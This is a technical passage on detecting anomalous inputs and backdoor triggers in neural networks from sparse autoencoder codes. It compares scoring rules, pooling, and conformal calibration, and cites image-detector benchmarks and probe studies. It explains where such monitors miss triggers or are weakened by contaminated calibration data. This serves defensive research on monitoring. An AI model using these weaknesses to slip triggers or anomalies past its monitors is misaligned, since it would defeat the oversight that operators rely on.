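If the same overlap held with 64 active latents, a sentence and its paraphrase would share about 49 of them. A new token will rarely have a neighbour closer than a paraphrase, so even a very good match would usually lack about 15 of its latents. Tokens B, C and E each differ from an ordinary token by about one latent, so nearest-neighbour scoring would miss all three, and probably D.

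Small changes of context can alter a code even more. *Beyond a Bag of Features* describes an experiment that put one to five adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and recorded which latents fired on the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the latents active on the bare noun switched off, even though the noun still named the same kind of object. Some of this loss is unavoidable in a top-k code, since every new latent displaces another.

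The same paper gives a reason to doubt that overlap of active sets is a better measure than distance between raw activations. When the researchers grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by similarity, the Jaccard index recovered human categories slightly less well than cosine similarity on raw activations. But they also found that text snippets that shared many latents usually had a recognisable theme, such as political conferences, so overlap does carry information about meaning.

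### Why most unrelated tokens look equally far apart

If latents fire independently, two unrelated tokens share $\sum_j p_j^2$ latents on average. With equal firing rates this is

$$\frac{64^2}{16{,}384} = 0.25.$$

About 78% of unrelated pairs share no latents, so their squared distance is 128, the maximum possible. The average across all unrelated pairs is 127.5. The nearest of a million unrelated codes would typically share only five latents with the new token, for a squared distance of 118.

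The distance is therefore saturated. It shows whether the trusted data contain a close match, but if they don't, it barely depends on how unusual the token is. An ordinary sentence on a subject missing from the trusted data would get nearly the same score as a real anomaly.

Latents fire at different rates, and those that fire on almost every token make unrelated tokens look similar. Suppose ten latents each fire on 90% of tokens, while the others fill the remaining 55 places equally often. Two unrelated tokens then have 8.3 latents in common on average, and 8.1 of these are among the ten. An anomalous token that activates those ten as usual would have just as many in common.

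Karne's figure for unrelated sentences, 0.13, suggests that false overlap is common in practice. At one middle layer, 22 latents were active on average, so an index of 0.13 corresponds to about five shared latents. If all latents fired equally often, chance would produce an index of 0.03. Dense latents may not be the only cause of the higher figure, because every token compared came at the end of a sentence and probably activated latents for sentence endings.

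### Weighting shared latents by rarity

A detector can reduce false overlap by giving each latent a weight $w_j$ that falls with its firing rate. The weighted Jaccard index is

$$J_w(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j \in S(x)\cap S(y)} w_j}{\sum_{j \in S(x)\cup S(y)} w_j}.$$

The simplest weight is the inverse rate, $w_j = 1/\hat p_j$. With this weight, however, the rarest active latent largely determines which stored tokens count as near, much as it dominates the diagonal Mahalanobis distance.

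The latent's surprisal, $w_j = -\ln \hat p_j$, is a milder weight. Search engines use a similar formula so that a word like "the" hardly affects which documents match a query. A latent with a firing rate of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, so sharing one latent that fires at the mean rate adds more to the overlap than sharing all ten of the dense latents above. Weighting reduces those ten latents' share of the overlap between unrelated tokens from 98% to 45%.

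Weighting barely helps to detect token B. Suppose an ordinary token shares 49 of its 64 latents with its nearest neighbour, and every latent fires at the mean rate. The Jaccard index is then 0.62. Replacing one shared latent with an unseen one lowers the index to 0.60 without weights and 0.59 with them. The index probably varies by more than that among ordinary tokens.

### Storage and search

Sparse codes take little space to store. Each active latent needs two bytes for its index in the dictionary and two for its strength, so a code with 64 active latents takes up 256 bytes. A million such codes need 256 megabytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes for a million raw activation vectors of 2,048 dimensions at two bytes per dimension.

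For each latent, the detector can keep a list of the trusted tokens on which that latent fired. It can then check a new code by reading only the lists for the latents active in that code, instead of comparing the code with every stored one. On average it reads $N\sum_j p_j^2$ entries, the number of stored tokens times the average overlap between two tokens. That is 250,000 entries with equal firing rates and 8.3 million with the ten dense latents, whose lists contain nearly all of those entries. Leaving dense latents out of the search therefore avoids most of the reading as well as most of the false overlap.

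Storing a small sample may also be enough. In the ImageNet test, Sun, Ming and colleagues found that a random 1% of the images gave an FPR95 of 54.3%, about the same as the full set. They lowered $m$ from 1,000 to 10 to suit the smaller set. Processing one image took 10.3 milliseconds with the full set and 7.0 with the sample, no longer than the fastest detectors they tested. However, each ImageNet class has about 1,000 images. A random sample of text would miss many rare topics, and ordinary tokens on those topics would then look anomalous.

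In text, the nearest neighbours of a trusted token are likely to come from its own document. If the detector sets its threshold on trusted tokens without excluding neighbours from the same document, the distances will be too small, and tokens from new documents will trigger too many alarms.

### Comparing a code with a class average

If the trusted examples belong to known classes, the detector can store one class average for each, the mean code of its examples. Let $q_j$ be the firing rate of latent $j$ within class $c$. For on-off codes with $k$ active latents, the class average $\mu_c$ has the entries $q_j$, and its cosine similarity to a new code $z$ is

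$$\cos(z,\mu_c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert}\sum_{j\in S} q_j.$$

The score adds up how common each active latent is within the class.

Comparing an input with a class average instead of a stored example reduces saturation. Two members of a class have an average cosine similarity of $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2/k$. The average similarity between a member and the class average is the square root of this, $\lVert\mu_c\rVert/\sqrt{k}$, which is larger. In the autoencoder that Shin and Kim used, two images of the same class share about 5 of their 32 active latents. If the codes were on-off, the average similarity would be 0.16 between two images and 0.40 between an image and its class average.

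This score adds up firing rates rather than their logarithms, so it detects different anomalies than surprisal does. An active latent adds 0 if it never fired on the class and 0.01 if it fired on 1% of the class's examples, a negligible difference. But the absence of a latent that fires on 99% of the examples lowers the score by up to 0.99. Class averages are therefore better suited to token E than to token B.

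For example, suppose each input has 64 active latents, and that in some class 20 latents each fire on 90% of examples while the other active latents each fire on 10%. The typical similarity to the class average is then 0.57. Replacing one of the less common latents with one unseen in that class lowers the similarity by 0.003, and replacing one of the 20 common latents with a less common one lowers it by 0.022. But the number of common latents also varies between ordinary examples, which gives the similarity a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the detector could detect missing common latents only if several were missing.

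### SAID

Karmacharya and colleagues built a detector called SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection) on this idea. They tested it on two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ResNet-50. For each classifier, they trained top-k autoencoders on the activations of four layers, without changing the classifier. They encoded all the training images and stored the mean code of every class at every one of these layers.

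To score a new image, SAID takes the class the classifier predicts. At each of the four layers, it computes the cosine similarity between the image's code and the mean code of that class. It averages the four similarities and flags the image if the average is too low. The detector needs to store only 4,000 mean codes, or about 33 megabytes for ViT-B/16.

The main test used images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Five of the eight test sets are standard in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, which divides them into near sets, whose images are hard to detect, and far sets, whose images are easier. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes them briefly. The near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that people checked by hand. The far sets are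 iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). Karmacharya and colleagues added three sets that look nothing like ImageNet: handwritten digits, clothing, and COVID-related medical images.

The table gives the AUROC and FPR95 for SAID and six of its seven baselines, averaged over all eight sets and, separately, over the five standard ones. The relative Mahalanobis distance is an image's distance to the class mean minus its distance to the overall mean. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the activation that lies outside its main directions. SHE, the baseline most similar to SAID, compares the raw final-layer activation with the class average. The largest-logit score is the classifier's highest class score before it is converted to a probability.

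| Detector | ViT-B/16, eight sets | ViT-B/16, five sets | ResNet-50, eight sets | ResNet-50, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 / 26.4% | 0.889 / 38.8% | 0.896 / 30.5% | 0.840 / 46.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.894 / 35.2% | 0.871 / 44.7% | 0.740 / 57.8% | 0.658 / 73.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.890 / 35.8% | 0.875 / 43.8% | 0.856 / 40.3% | 0.823 / 51.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 / 37.1% | 0.837 / 48.4% | 0.872 / 34.1% | 0.803 / 52.3% |
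| ViM | 0.893 / 36.0% | 0.872 / 46.9% | 0.893 / 29.3% | 0.839 / 44.1% |
| SHE | 0.889 / 33.9% | 0.857 / 45.2% | 0.875 / 42.7% | 0.837 / 54.9% |
| Largest logit | 0.753 / 87.6% | 0.774 / 84.4% | 0.872 / 40.3% | 0.843 / 50.1% |

On ViT-B/16, SAID is clearly the best of these detectors, although more than half of its lead in AUROC comes from the three added sets. On ResNet-50, it is slightly ahead of ViM in AUROC and slightly behind in FPR95. Without the added sets, even the largest logit does about as well as SAID. SAID is weakest on SSB-hard, where its AUROC on ResNet-50 is 0.643, compared with 0.725 for the largest logit.

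A second test used images of familiar classes under unfamiliar conditions, such as blur, noise, different cameras, or paintings and sketches instead of photographs. SAID again had the best average on both classifiers.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the autoencoders. Using four layers instead of only the final one raised SAID's AUROC on every test set. Textures and corrupted images were easiest to detect at earlier layers, while NINCO and artistic images were easiest at the last. Nearest-neighbour scoring gained even more than SAID from the additional layers, although scoring by relative Mahalanobis distance sometimes got worse. None of the seven baselines measures the cosine similarity between raw activations and class averages at the same four layers, which would isolate the effect of the sparse codes.

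Karmacharya and colleagues also tested different design choices on ViT-B/16. Widening the dictionary helped up to about 1,024 latents and made little difference beyond that. The number of active latents mattered more, and performance improved until about 448 were active. Cosine similarity was the best distance overall of those they tried. They suggest that in a sparse code the pattern of active latents matters more than their overall strength. A plain average over layers performed about as well as more elaborate weightings, some of which helped only for particular kinds of anomaly.

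They also tested whether the latents could explain an alarm. GPT-5.5 labelled each latent from the images that activated it most, then judged whether the labels of an image's most active latents fitted that image. The labels fitted ordinary images more often than anomalous ones, especially at later layers. This suggests that an analyst could learn something from the latents, but the same model wrote and judged the labels, and the test covered only 400 images for each kind of anomaly.

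### Class Activation Profiles

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) also compare an image with the average of its predicted class, but they compare how activation is divided among the latents. They trained a top-k autoencoder with 7,680 latents, 128 of them active, on the final activation that ViT-B/16 uses to classify an image. Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card. They call the mean code of a class its Class Activation Profile.

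The score uses only the 15% of latents with the highest means in the predicted class, which gives a core set $K$ of 1,152 latents. It turns the activations of the image and of the class average into shares that add up to 1:

$$P_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_{j\in K} z_j}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{\mu_{c,i}}{\sum_{j\in K}\mu_{c,j}}.$$

It then measures how far the image's shares are from those of the class with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

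$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i \in K} P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

This divergence is closely related to surprisal. If $r$ core latents are equally active, it is the average of $-\ln Q_i$ over those latents, minus $\ln r$. An image therefore scores high if its active latents have small shares in the class average. If one latent is missing and the others keep their usual proportions, the divergence is $-\ln(1-Q_i)$, which is 0.69 nats for a latent with half of the total share and 0.05 nats for one with 5%.

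The score ignores every latent outside the core set. Suppose three core latents have average strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and an image activates them at exactly those strengths but also activates nine other latents at strength 5. Its divergence is 0, the most normal score possible. If the class average contained only those three latents, its cosine similarity to the image's whole code would be only 0.38. The score also ignores the total activation on the core set, although Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar images activate the core latents of their predicted class more weakly than real members do. It captures only the other difference they found, which is that unfamiliar images spread their activation more evenly among the core latents.

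On the five standard test sets, their method had the lowest average FPR95 in the main comparison, but not the highest AUROC. They later added two newer baselines, which apply the Mahalanobis distances to activations scaled to equal length:

| Detector on ViT-B/16 | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Class Activation Profiles | 40.96% | 0.873 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.40% | 0.876 |
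| Mahalanobis | 44.43% | 0.872 |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.35% | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled activations | 39.5% | 0.887 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled activations | 40.3% | 0.885 |

The two newer baselines have better averages than the profiles on both measures, and neither needs an autoencoder. The profiles' FPR95 may also be slightly too low, because Oh and colleagues tried twelve combinations of width and $k$ and chose the one with the lowest average FPR95 on the benchmark.

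On the same five sets, SAID averages 38.8% and 0.889, which is better than the profiles and about equal to the scaled Mahalanobis distance. The two papers' results for the relative Mahalanobis distance differ by less than half a percentage point, so this comparison is probably fair. But SAID uses four layers and the profiles only one, so the comparison doesn't show that cosine similarity is the better score.

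The profiles did less well elsewhere. On Swin, a transformer that processes images in local windows, the paper's main table gives them an FPR95 of 44.0%, against 41.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Averaging the results for individual test sets gives 43.6% and 43.9% respectively, almost a tie, and the profiles' AUROC was slightly lower. Oh and colleagues attribute the weaker performance on Swin to less sharply defined class averages. With CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, as the normal data, the profiles' FPR95 was 45.4%, compared with 40.2% for ViM and 45.0% for nearest neighbours on raw activations.

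### Which distance works best

The two papers' findings on cosine similarity conflict. When Oh and colleagues replaced their divergence with other distances to the class profile, average FPR95 rose from 41.0% to 44.8% with Euclidean distance and to 57.5% with cosine. Cosine was especially poor on the far sets, where it accepted 48% of anomalies as normal, compared with 25% for the divergence.

One possible reason is the use of a core set. When an image activates latents that are unusual for its class, they make the code vector longer without adding to the overlap, so cosine similarity over the whole code falls. A detector that discards those latents before computing the similarity loses that evidence. Another possibility is that activation strength matters more at the final layer. Euclidean distance, which did better in this test, is sensitive to weak activation of the core latents, while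 cosine similarity is not. Computing cosine similarity over the full codes of Oh and colleagues would help to separate these explanations.

### From image classes to text

Both methods need a predicted class, which an image classifier always provides. Open-ended text has no such classes, and neither paper tests a language model. If the model's predicted next token served as the class, a million trusted tokens would average only ten per class with a vocabulary of 100,000. Grouping similar trusted codes and storing each group's mean seems more practical, though the groups would have to be narrow enough that their members share many latents.

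A single average over all trusted tokens would not work. If all latents fired equally often, every on-off code with 64 active latents would have the same cosine similarity to that average, 0.0625. With realistic firing rates, the score would depend mainly on how many dense latents are active. It might detect token E, but it would miss most other anomalies.

The image codes are also much denser than those of most language model autoencoders. SAID's autoencoders for ViT-B/16 have 2,048 latents, with 128 active at the two earlier layers and 384 at the two later ones. Those for ResNet-50 have 1,024, with 64 or 96 active. Between 6% and 19% of latents are active, compared with 0.4% in the running example. Two random sets of 384 latents out of 2,048 share 72 on average, so the distances are far from saturated. The Class Activation Profiles are closer to language model codes, with 1.7% active, but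 two random sets still share about two latents, compared with 0.25 in the running example. SAID's accuracy also kept improving until about a fifth of the latents were active, so its results are weak evidence that class averages would work on much sparser codes.

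## From token scores to a decision about an input

Each token has its own code and score, but the decision is usually about a whole prompt or answer. The detector therefore has to combine the token scores into one number and use a threshold that keeps false alarms rare for both short and long texts.

### What each pooling rule keeps

The detector can use the score of the last token, the mean, the maximum, or a high quantile such as the 99th percentile, which 1% of tokens exceed. The best choice depends on how many tokens the anomaly affects. Suppose the summed surprisal of ordinary tokens is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 16 nats as before, and varies independently from token to token. One anomaly is a trigger that replaces ten typical latents on a single token with unseen ones, which adds 105 nats to that token. Another is a diffuse change that adds 2 nats to every token.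 In a text of 2,000 tokens they have these effects:

| Pooled score | Standard deviation on ordinary texts | Rise from the trigger | Rise from the diffuse change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 nats | 0.05 nats | 2 nats |
| Maximum | 5.4 nats | about 50 nats | 2 nats |
| 99th percentile | 1.3 nats | 0.3 nats | 2 nats |
| Last token | 16 nats | 0, unless the model carries the effect forward | 2 nats |

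The mean easily detects the diffuse change but misses the trigger, while the maximum does the reverse. The 99th percentile suits anomalies that affect more than about 20 of the 2,000 tokens. The last token's score can reflect anything earlier in the text, because the model's activations there depend on all the preceding tokens, but it may not reflect a trigger that no longer matters by the end.

A detector can also pool the codes before scoring them. Winnicki and colleagues count a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation exceeds a threshold specific to that latent, and as present in a paragraph if it is present in any sentence. This pooled set keeps token B's new latent but loses the forbidden pair in C (as does counting co-occurrences by sentence) and the absence in E, because the missing latent fires on other tokens. The set also grows quickly with text length. If all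 latents in the running example fired independently at the mean rate, 100 tokens would activate about 5,300 of the 16,384 latents, and 1,000 tokens would activate 98% of them. Real texts activate fewer because their latents repeat, but the detector still needs firing rates estimated from pooled sets of trusted texts of similar length.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes another way to pool codes, which keeps the few strongest latents on each token and sums their activations over the text. The sum gives more weight to latents that stay active, so it is closer to a mean than to a maximum.

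### Evidence from supervised probes

Most evidence on pooling comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents, of which an average of 64 were active per token. Taking each latent's maximum over the text worked much better for detecting harassment and violence than using the last token's latent values. The last token worked better for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, perhaps because the model gathers that information there and the other tokens mostly add noise. Probes on raw activations did worse when they used maxima. A maximum makes more sense for latents, since each is meant to represent something by itself.

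*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also found that the best rule varied, with the last token best for recognising environmental content and the maximum best for social and governance content. Maxima may help an anomaly detector less than a probe, because a probe can learn from labels to ignore latents that don't matter for its task, and an anomaly detector has no labels.

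The clearest evidence about length comes from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the raw activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on very long prompts filled with source code, and the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

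| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum over single tokens (five versions) | 0–1.7% | 1.9–82.1% |
| Highest weighted mean of ten consecutive tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probes were also trained differently, so not every difference in their results is due to pooling. Still, the two that averaged token scores missed nearly all the attacks, and most of those that took the maximum flagged too many benign prompts.

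*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the highest mean over a short window as a score for probes. This score is a useful compromise only if the anomaly lasts about as long as the window. In the running example, the mean of ten independent tokens has a standard deviation of 5.1 nats. The one-token trigger raises that mean by 10.5 nats, which is easy to miss among 2,000 windows. A trigger that activates only three unseen latents on each of ten consecutive tokens raises it by 31.5 nats, about six standard deviations.

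### Length and correlated tokens

If a token score exceeds the threshold with probability $q$ on ordinary text, and tokens are independent, the maximum flags a text of $T$ tokens with probability

$$1-(1-q)^T \approx 1-e^{-qT}.$$

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per token sounds strict, but it flags 18% of ordinary texts with 2,000 tokens:

| Length | Texts flagged at 1 in 10,000 per token | Token rate that flags 1% of texts |
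|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% | 100 per million |
| 2,000 tokens | 18% | 5 per million |
| 100,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 0.1 per million |

A million trusted tokens include only about five that score above the threshold needed for 2,000-token texts, so they barely determine that threshold, and they don't determine the one for 100,000-token texts at all. If the scores were Gaussian, the threshold for 2,000-token texts would be only 11 nats higher than the one for 100-token texts. The difference could be much larger with the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, where a single rare latent can add thousands to the score.

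The threshold on the mean needs the opposite correction. The mean varies less by chance in longer texts, so a threshold set on short texts is too lenient for long ones.

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, however. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how many consecutive tokens a latent stays active in five language models. The typical run was longer in deeper layers, though it levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the network. Shuffling the tokens within each text removed most of the increase with depth while keeping firing rates the same, so frequent firing doesn't explain these runs. A rare latent that stays active for ten tokens can produce ten high scores from one event.

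Statisticians describe this clustering with the extremal index $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, give the approximation

$$P(\text{maximum} \le u) \approx F(u)^{T\theta},$$

where $F(u)$ is the probability that one token scores at most $u$, and $1/\theta$ is the average number of high scores in a cluster. If high scores come in clusters of ten, a 2,000-token text behaves like 200 independent tokens. The detector then flags 2% of such texts instead of 18%, and can hold the rate to 1% with 50 false alarms per million tokens instead of 5.

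One can estimate $\theta$ from trusted texts by dividing the number of clusters by the number of scores above the threshold. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes a method in which a cluster ends after a fixed number of scores below the threshold. The approximation assumes that the sequence behaves the same way throughout, which is not true of a document that changes topic.

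Correlation makes the mean less reliable. If it makes the variance of the mean 20 times larger, the standard deviation in the 2,000-token example rises from 0.36 to 1.6 nats, and the diffuse change of 2 nats is no longer easy to detect.

### Calibration on held-out texts

It is safer to calibrate the pooled score on whole trusted texts, which requires no formula for how tokens depend on one another. Suppose $n$ held-out trusted texts have scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and a new text has score $s$. Its conformal p-value is

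$$p = \frac{1 + |\{\, i : s_i \ge s \,\}|}{n+1}.$$

With 999 held-out texts, a detector with a p-value threshold of 0.01 flags a new text if at most nine of them score at least as high. The method works with any score because it uses only the ranking. It assumes that the held-out texts and a normal new text are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new text is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the false-alarm rate is 1%.

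*SConU* (2025) applies this formula to the uncertainty of a language model's answers and leaves questions with very low p-values unanswered. With $n$ calibration texts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration texts.

The 1% is also only an average over possible calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 999 calibration texts, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so an unlucky choice of texts could give 1.5%. They also construct stricter p-values that remain valid for a chosen share of calibration sets but detect fewer anomalies.

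P-values from different inputs are not independent when they all depend on the same calibration texts. Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether a batch contains any anomaly, assumes independent p-values. Bates and colleagues show that when a batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, the method's nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%.

Even when the overall false alarm rate is 1%, the rate can be near zero on short texts and much higher on long ones. Calibrating separately by length solves this but leaves less data for each calibration. If 1,000 texts are split equally into five length groups, each group has only 200, so no p-value can be below about 0.5%. Alternatively, one can first adjust the maximum for length using an estimated $\theta$, then calibrate the adjusted score on all the texts together. Errors in $\theta$ would then affect only how evenly the false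 alarms are spread across lengths.

The texts used for calibration must not be the ones that supplied the firing rates, means or stored neighbours. As with counts of new pairs, a threshold set on the same texts would be too low, and ordinary texts would trigger too many alarms. *ConfHit* (2026) requires the score to come from training independent of the calibration data. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal anomaly detection to language-model agents, describes the usual solution, which is to fit the score on one part of the trusted data and calibrate it on another. The layer and pooling rule should also be chosen before calibration.

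Anomalies hidden in the calibration texts usually make the detector miss more anomalies in new texts, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains. If ten of the 999 calibration texts contain the same backdoor trigger and score very high, a new text with that trigger has to outscore at least one of them to cause an alarm at the 1% level.

### False alarms from benign changes

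The guarantee from conformal calibration no longer holds once normal live inputs differ from the trusted ones. Suppose a latent for Portuguese fires on one trusted token in 10,000, but then users start writing in Portuguese and it fires on every token. The latent has a surprisal of 9.2 nats and displaces latents that average 4, so the mean score rises by 5.2 nats. Even allowing for correlation between tokens, that is more than three standard deviations in the 2,000-token example. The detector would flag most Portuguese texts, although the model may handle them normally. A new file format or topic could have the same effect.

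*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this can be, using raw last-token activations instead of sparse codes. It calibrated detectors on bank customers' questions about 38 subjects, with a false-alarm budget of 5%. It then tested the detectors on paraphrases that kept the customer's intent, and on questions about 39 other banking subjects, which they were supposed to reject.

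| Detector | Benign paraphrases rejected | Questions on other subjects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 18% |
| PCA | 89% | 12% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73% | 9% |

All three detectors rejected about 5% of ordinary film reviews, as intended, when calibrated on reviews from the same source. The calibration therefore worked until the wording changed, and the detectors then reacted far more to the wording than to the subject. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have given them an easily detected common style. No comparable test on sparse codes seems to exist, but Tillman and Mossing found that their max-pooled SAE probes transferred poorly from English to other languages.

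A benign change can also hide anomalies by moving all inputs away from the trusted data. In SciQ, a science quiz dataset that Johnston and colleagues used, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. Their detectors had an average AUROC of only 0.52 on it with Mistral 7B. The average was 0.91 on a dataset about city populations with a similar reversal, so such a change doesn't always make detection fail.

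If the live inputs contain familiar kinds of text in different proportions, an operator can reweight the calibration texts to match. Reweighting can't help with a language or format missing from the trusted data, but the operator can still watch for a sudden rise in alarms. Li and colleagues do this with a running product that starts at 1. With a 5% budget and their default settings, each alarm multiplies the product by about 6 and each accepted input multiplies it by about 0.74. If the true alarm rate stays within the budget, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Three alarms in a row at the start would take it past 100. Crossing that level indicates that the inputs have changed, but a reviewer must still determine whether the change is harmless.

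### Reading an alarm

An additive score makes this review easier, because it splits exactly into parts. For the mean summed surprisal, let $f_j$ be the share of the text's tokens on which latent $j$ is active. The difference between the text's score and the trusted average is

$$\sum_j (f_j-\hat p_j)\,(-\ln \hat p_j),$$

with smoothed rates inside the logarithm for latents that never fired. A reviewer can sort the latents by their terms. In the Portuguese example, the language latent is at the top with 9.2 nats, and the latents it displaced have negative terms. For a maximum, the reviewer goes to the highest-scoring token and sorts its active latents in the same way.

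The diagonal Mahalanobis distance can also be broken down by latent, and the pair score by pair, so the reviewer could trace token C's alarm to the two latents that had never fired together. With nearest-neighbour scores, the reviewer can instead read the closest trusted example beside the new text. None of these shows what caused the anomaly. For instance, if ten latents always fire together, all ten may appear in the list as separate evidence of one event.

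The list is also only as useful as the descriptions of the latents, and rare latents are often poorly described. Descriptions usually come from text on which the latent fires. A latent that fired once in a million trusted tokens has one example there, and an unseen latent has none, so the reviewer would have to search a much larger body of text. Winnicki and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis and check it against passages where the latent fires and passages from other subjects. This check is hardest for the rare latents that contribute most to an alarm.

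## How the scores compare when thousands of latents are rarely active

Most of the scores miss most of the five test tokens. The values in the table below come from analyzing the constructed example with a million trusted tokens, not from an experiment. Each value is the change in the score relative to token A, except in the second column, which shows how much the score varies between ordinary tokens.

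| Score | Standard deviation on ordinary tokens | A | B: new latent | C: new pair | D: one strong latent | E: one absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen-latent count | 0.014 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summed surprisal | 16 nats | 0 | +10.5 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Full Bernoulli likelihood | about 16 nats | 0 | +10.5 | 0 | 0 | +8.6 |
| Pair score | at least 22 nats | 0 | about 0 | +4.6 | 0 | about 0 |
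| Diagonal Mahalanobis, squared, floor of 0.0001 | 2,000 or more | 0 | +9,750 | about 0 | +1,600 | up to +350 |
| Nearest neighbour, squared distance | about 7 | 0 | up to +2 | up to +2 | +4 to +8 | up to +2 |
| Class average, cosine similarity | 0.03 | 0 | −0.003 | 0 | −0.03 to +0.01 | −0.02 |

The spread for the diagonal distance assumes 1,000 latents with a firing rate of 0.0001 and strengths that vary by half their mean. The spread for nearest neighbours assumes that an ordinary token shares each of its latents with its neighbour independently, with the probability measured for paraphrases.

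Only the unseen-latent count clearly flags B. Whether the diagonal distance also flags it depends on the variance floor. With a floor of 0.0001, B scores about as high as an ordinary token with two of the 1,000 rare latents active, and about one ordinary token in 200 has two. With a floor of 0.001, the new latent adds hardly more to the distance than a single rare latent does.

No score in the table flags C, D or E. D can even get a more normal score when compared with a class average, because tripling one latent's strength raises the similarity by 0.01 if that latent is common in the class. If the latent is uncommon in the class, the similarity falls by 0.03.

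Each anomaly affects only one latent or one pair, so the most extreme single term is a better score than the sum. For C, that term is the most negative PMI. If the detector keeps only pairs with at least 22 expected joint firings, about 1,700 of a typical token's 2,016 pairs remain, given the firing rates estimated below. If each pair's PMI has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the most negative PMI on an ordinary token would be about −1.7 nats, far less extreme than C's −4.6.

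D's most extreme term is a strength four standard deviations above the latent's mean. If strengths were Gaussian, about 0.2% of ordinary tokens would have a latent that extreme among their 64.

E is harder because a latent that fires on 99% of trusted tokens is silent on the other 1%, so flagging every token that lacks it gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If ten latents each fire that often, independently of one another, nearly 10% of ordinary tokens lack at least one of them. Only 0.02% of ordinary tokens contain an unseen latent.

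### Data, memory and computing cost

| Score | Quantities estimated | Memory | Work per token | Most that one latent can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen-latent count | 16,384 yes-or-no entries | 2 KB | 64 lookups | 1 |
| Summed surprisal | 16,384 rates | 66 KB | 64 additions | 14.5 nats |
| Full Bernoulli likelihood | 16,384 rates | 66 KB | 64 additions | 14.5 nats |
| Pair score | 134 million joint counts | 540 MB | 2,016 lookups | about 12 nats in each of 63 pairs |
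| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 32,768 means and variances | 131 KB | 64 terms | 10,000 at strength 1, 90,000 at strength 3 |
| Nearest neighbours | None, but stores 64 million activations | 256 MB | 250,000 to 8.3 million list entries | No limit with Euclidean distance |
| Averages of 1,000 classes | 16.4 million means | 66 MB | 64 multiplications | Limited, since cosine stays between 0 and 1 |

The rarer an event is, the more trusted data it takes to estimate its rate. Estimating a latent's firing rate to within about 10% takes 100 firings, which means 25,600 tokens for a latent with the mean rate and a million for one that fires once in 10,000 tokens. Estimating how often two latents fire together takes 6.6 million tokens for the average pair. Class averages need less data for their common latents, since 100 examples are enough to estimate a rate of 0.9 to within about 0.03. These figures assume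 independent tokens, so real text requires more.

For a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens, a 10% error in the estimated rate changes the surprisal by only 0.1 nats but changes the diagonal distance by about 1,000.

### From a thousand to a million trusted tokens

The number of latents that never fire on a small trusted set depends on how unequal the firing rates are. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that firing rates in three top-k autoencoders of different sizes followed an approximate power law over the middle of the range, with an exponent between −1.0 and −1.2. The rarest latents fired even less often than the law predicts.

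With an exponent of −1, the $r$-th most common latent in the running example has a rate of about $7.4/r$, capped at 1, so that the rates sum to 64. After $N$ trusted tokens, the expected number of unseen latents on the next ordinary token is

$$\sum_r p_r\,(1-p_r)^N.$$

This is 4.6 for $N = 1{,}000$, or 3.9 with an exponent of −1.2. The following comparison uses an exponent of −1 for everything except the figure for latents unseen after a million tokens. The power law leaves out the rarest latents, so that figure is the one assumed earlier.

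| | 1,000 trusted tokens | 1,000,000 trusted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen latents on an ordinary token | 4.6 | 0.0002 |
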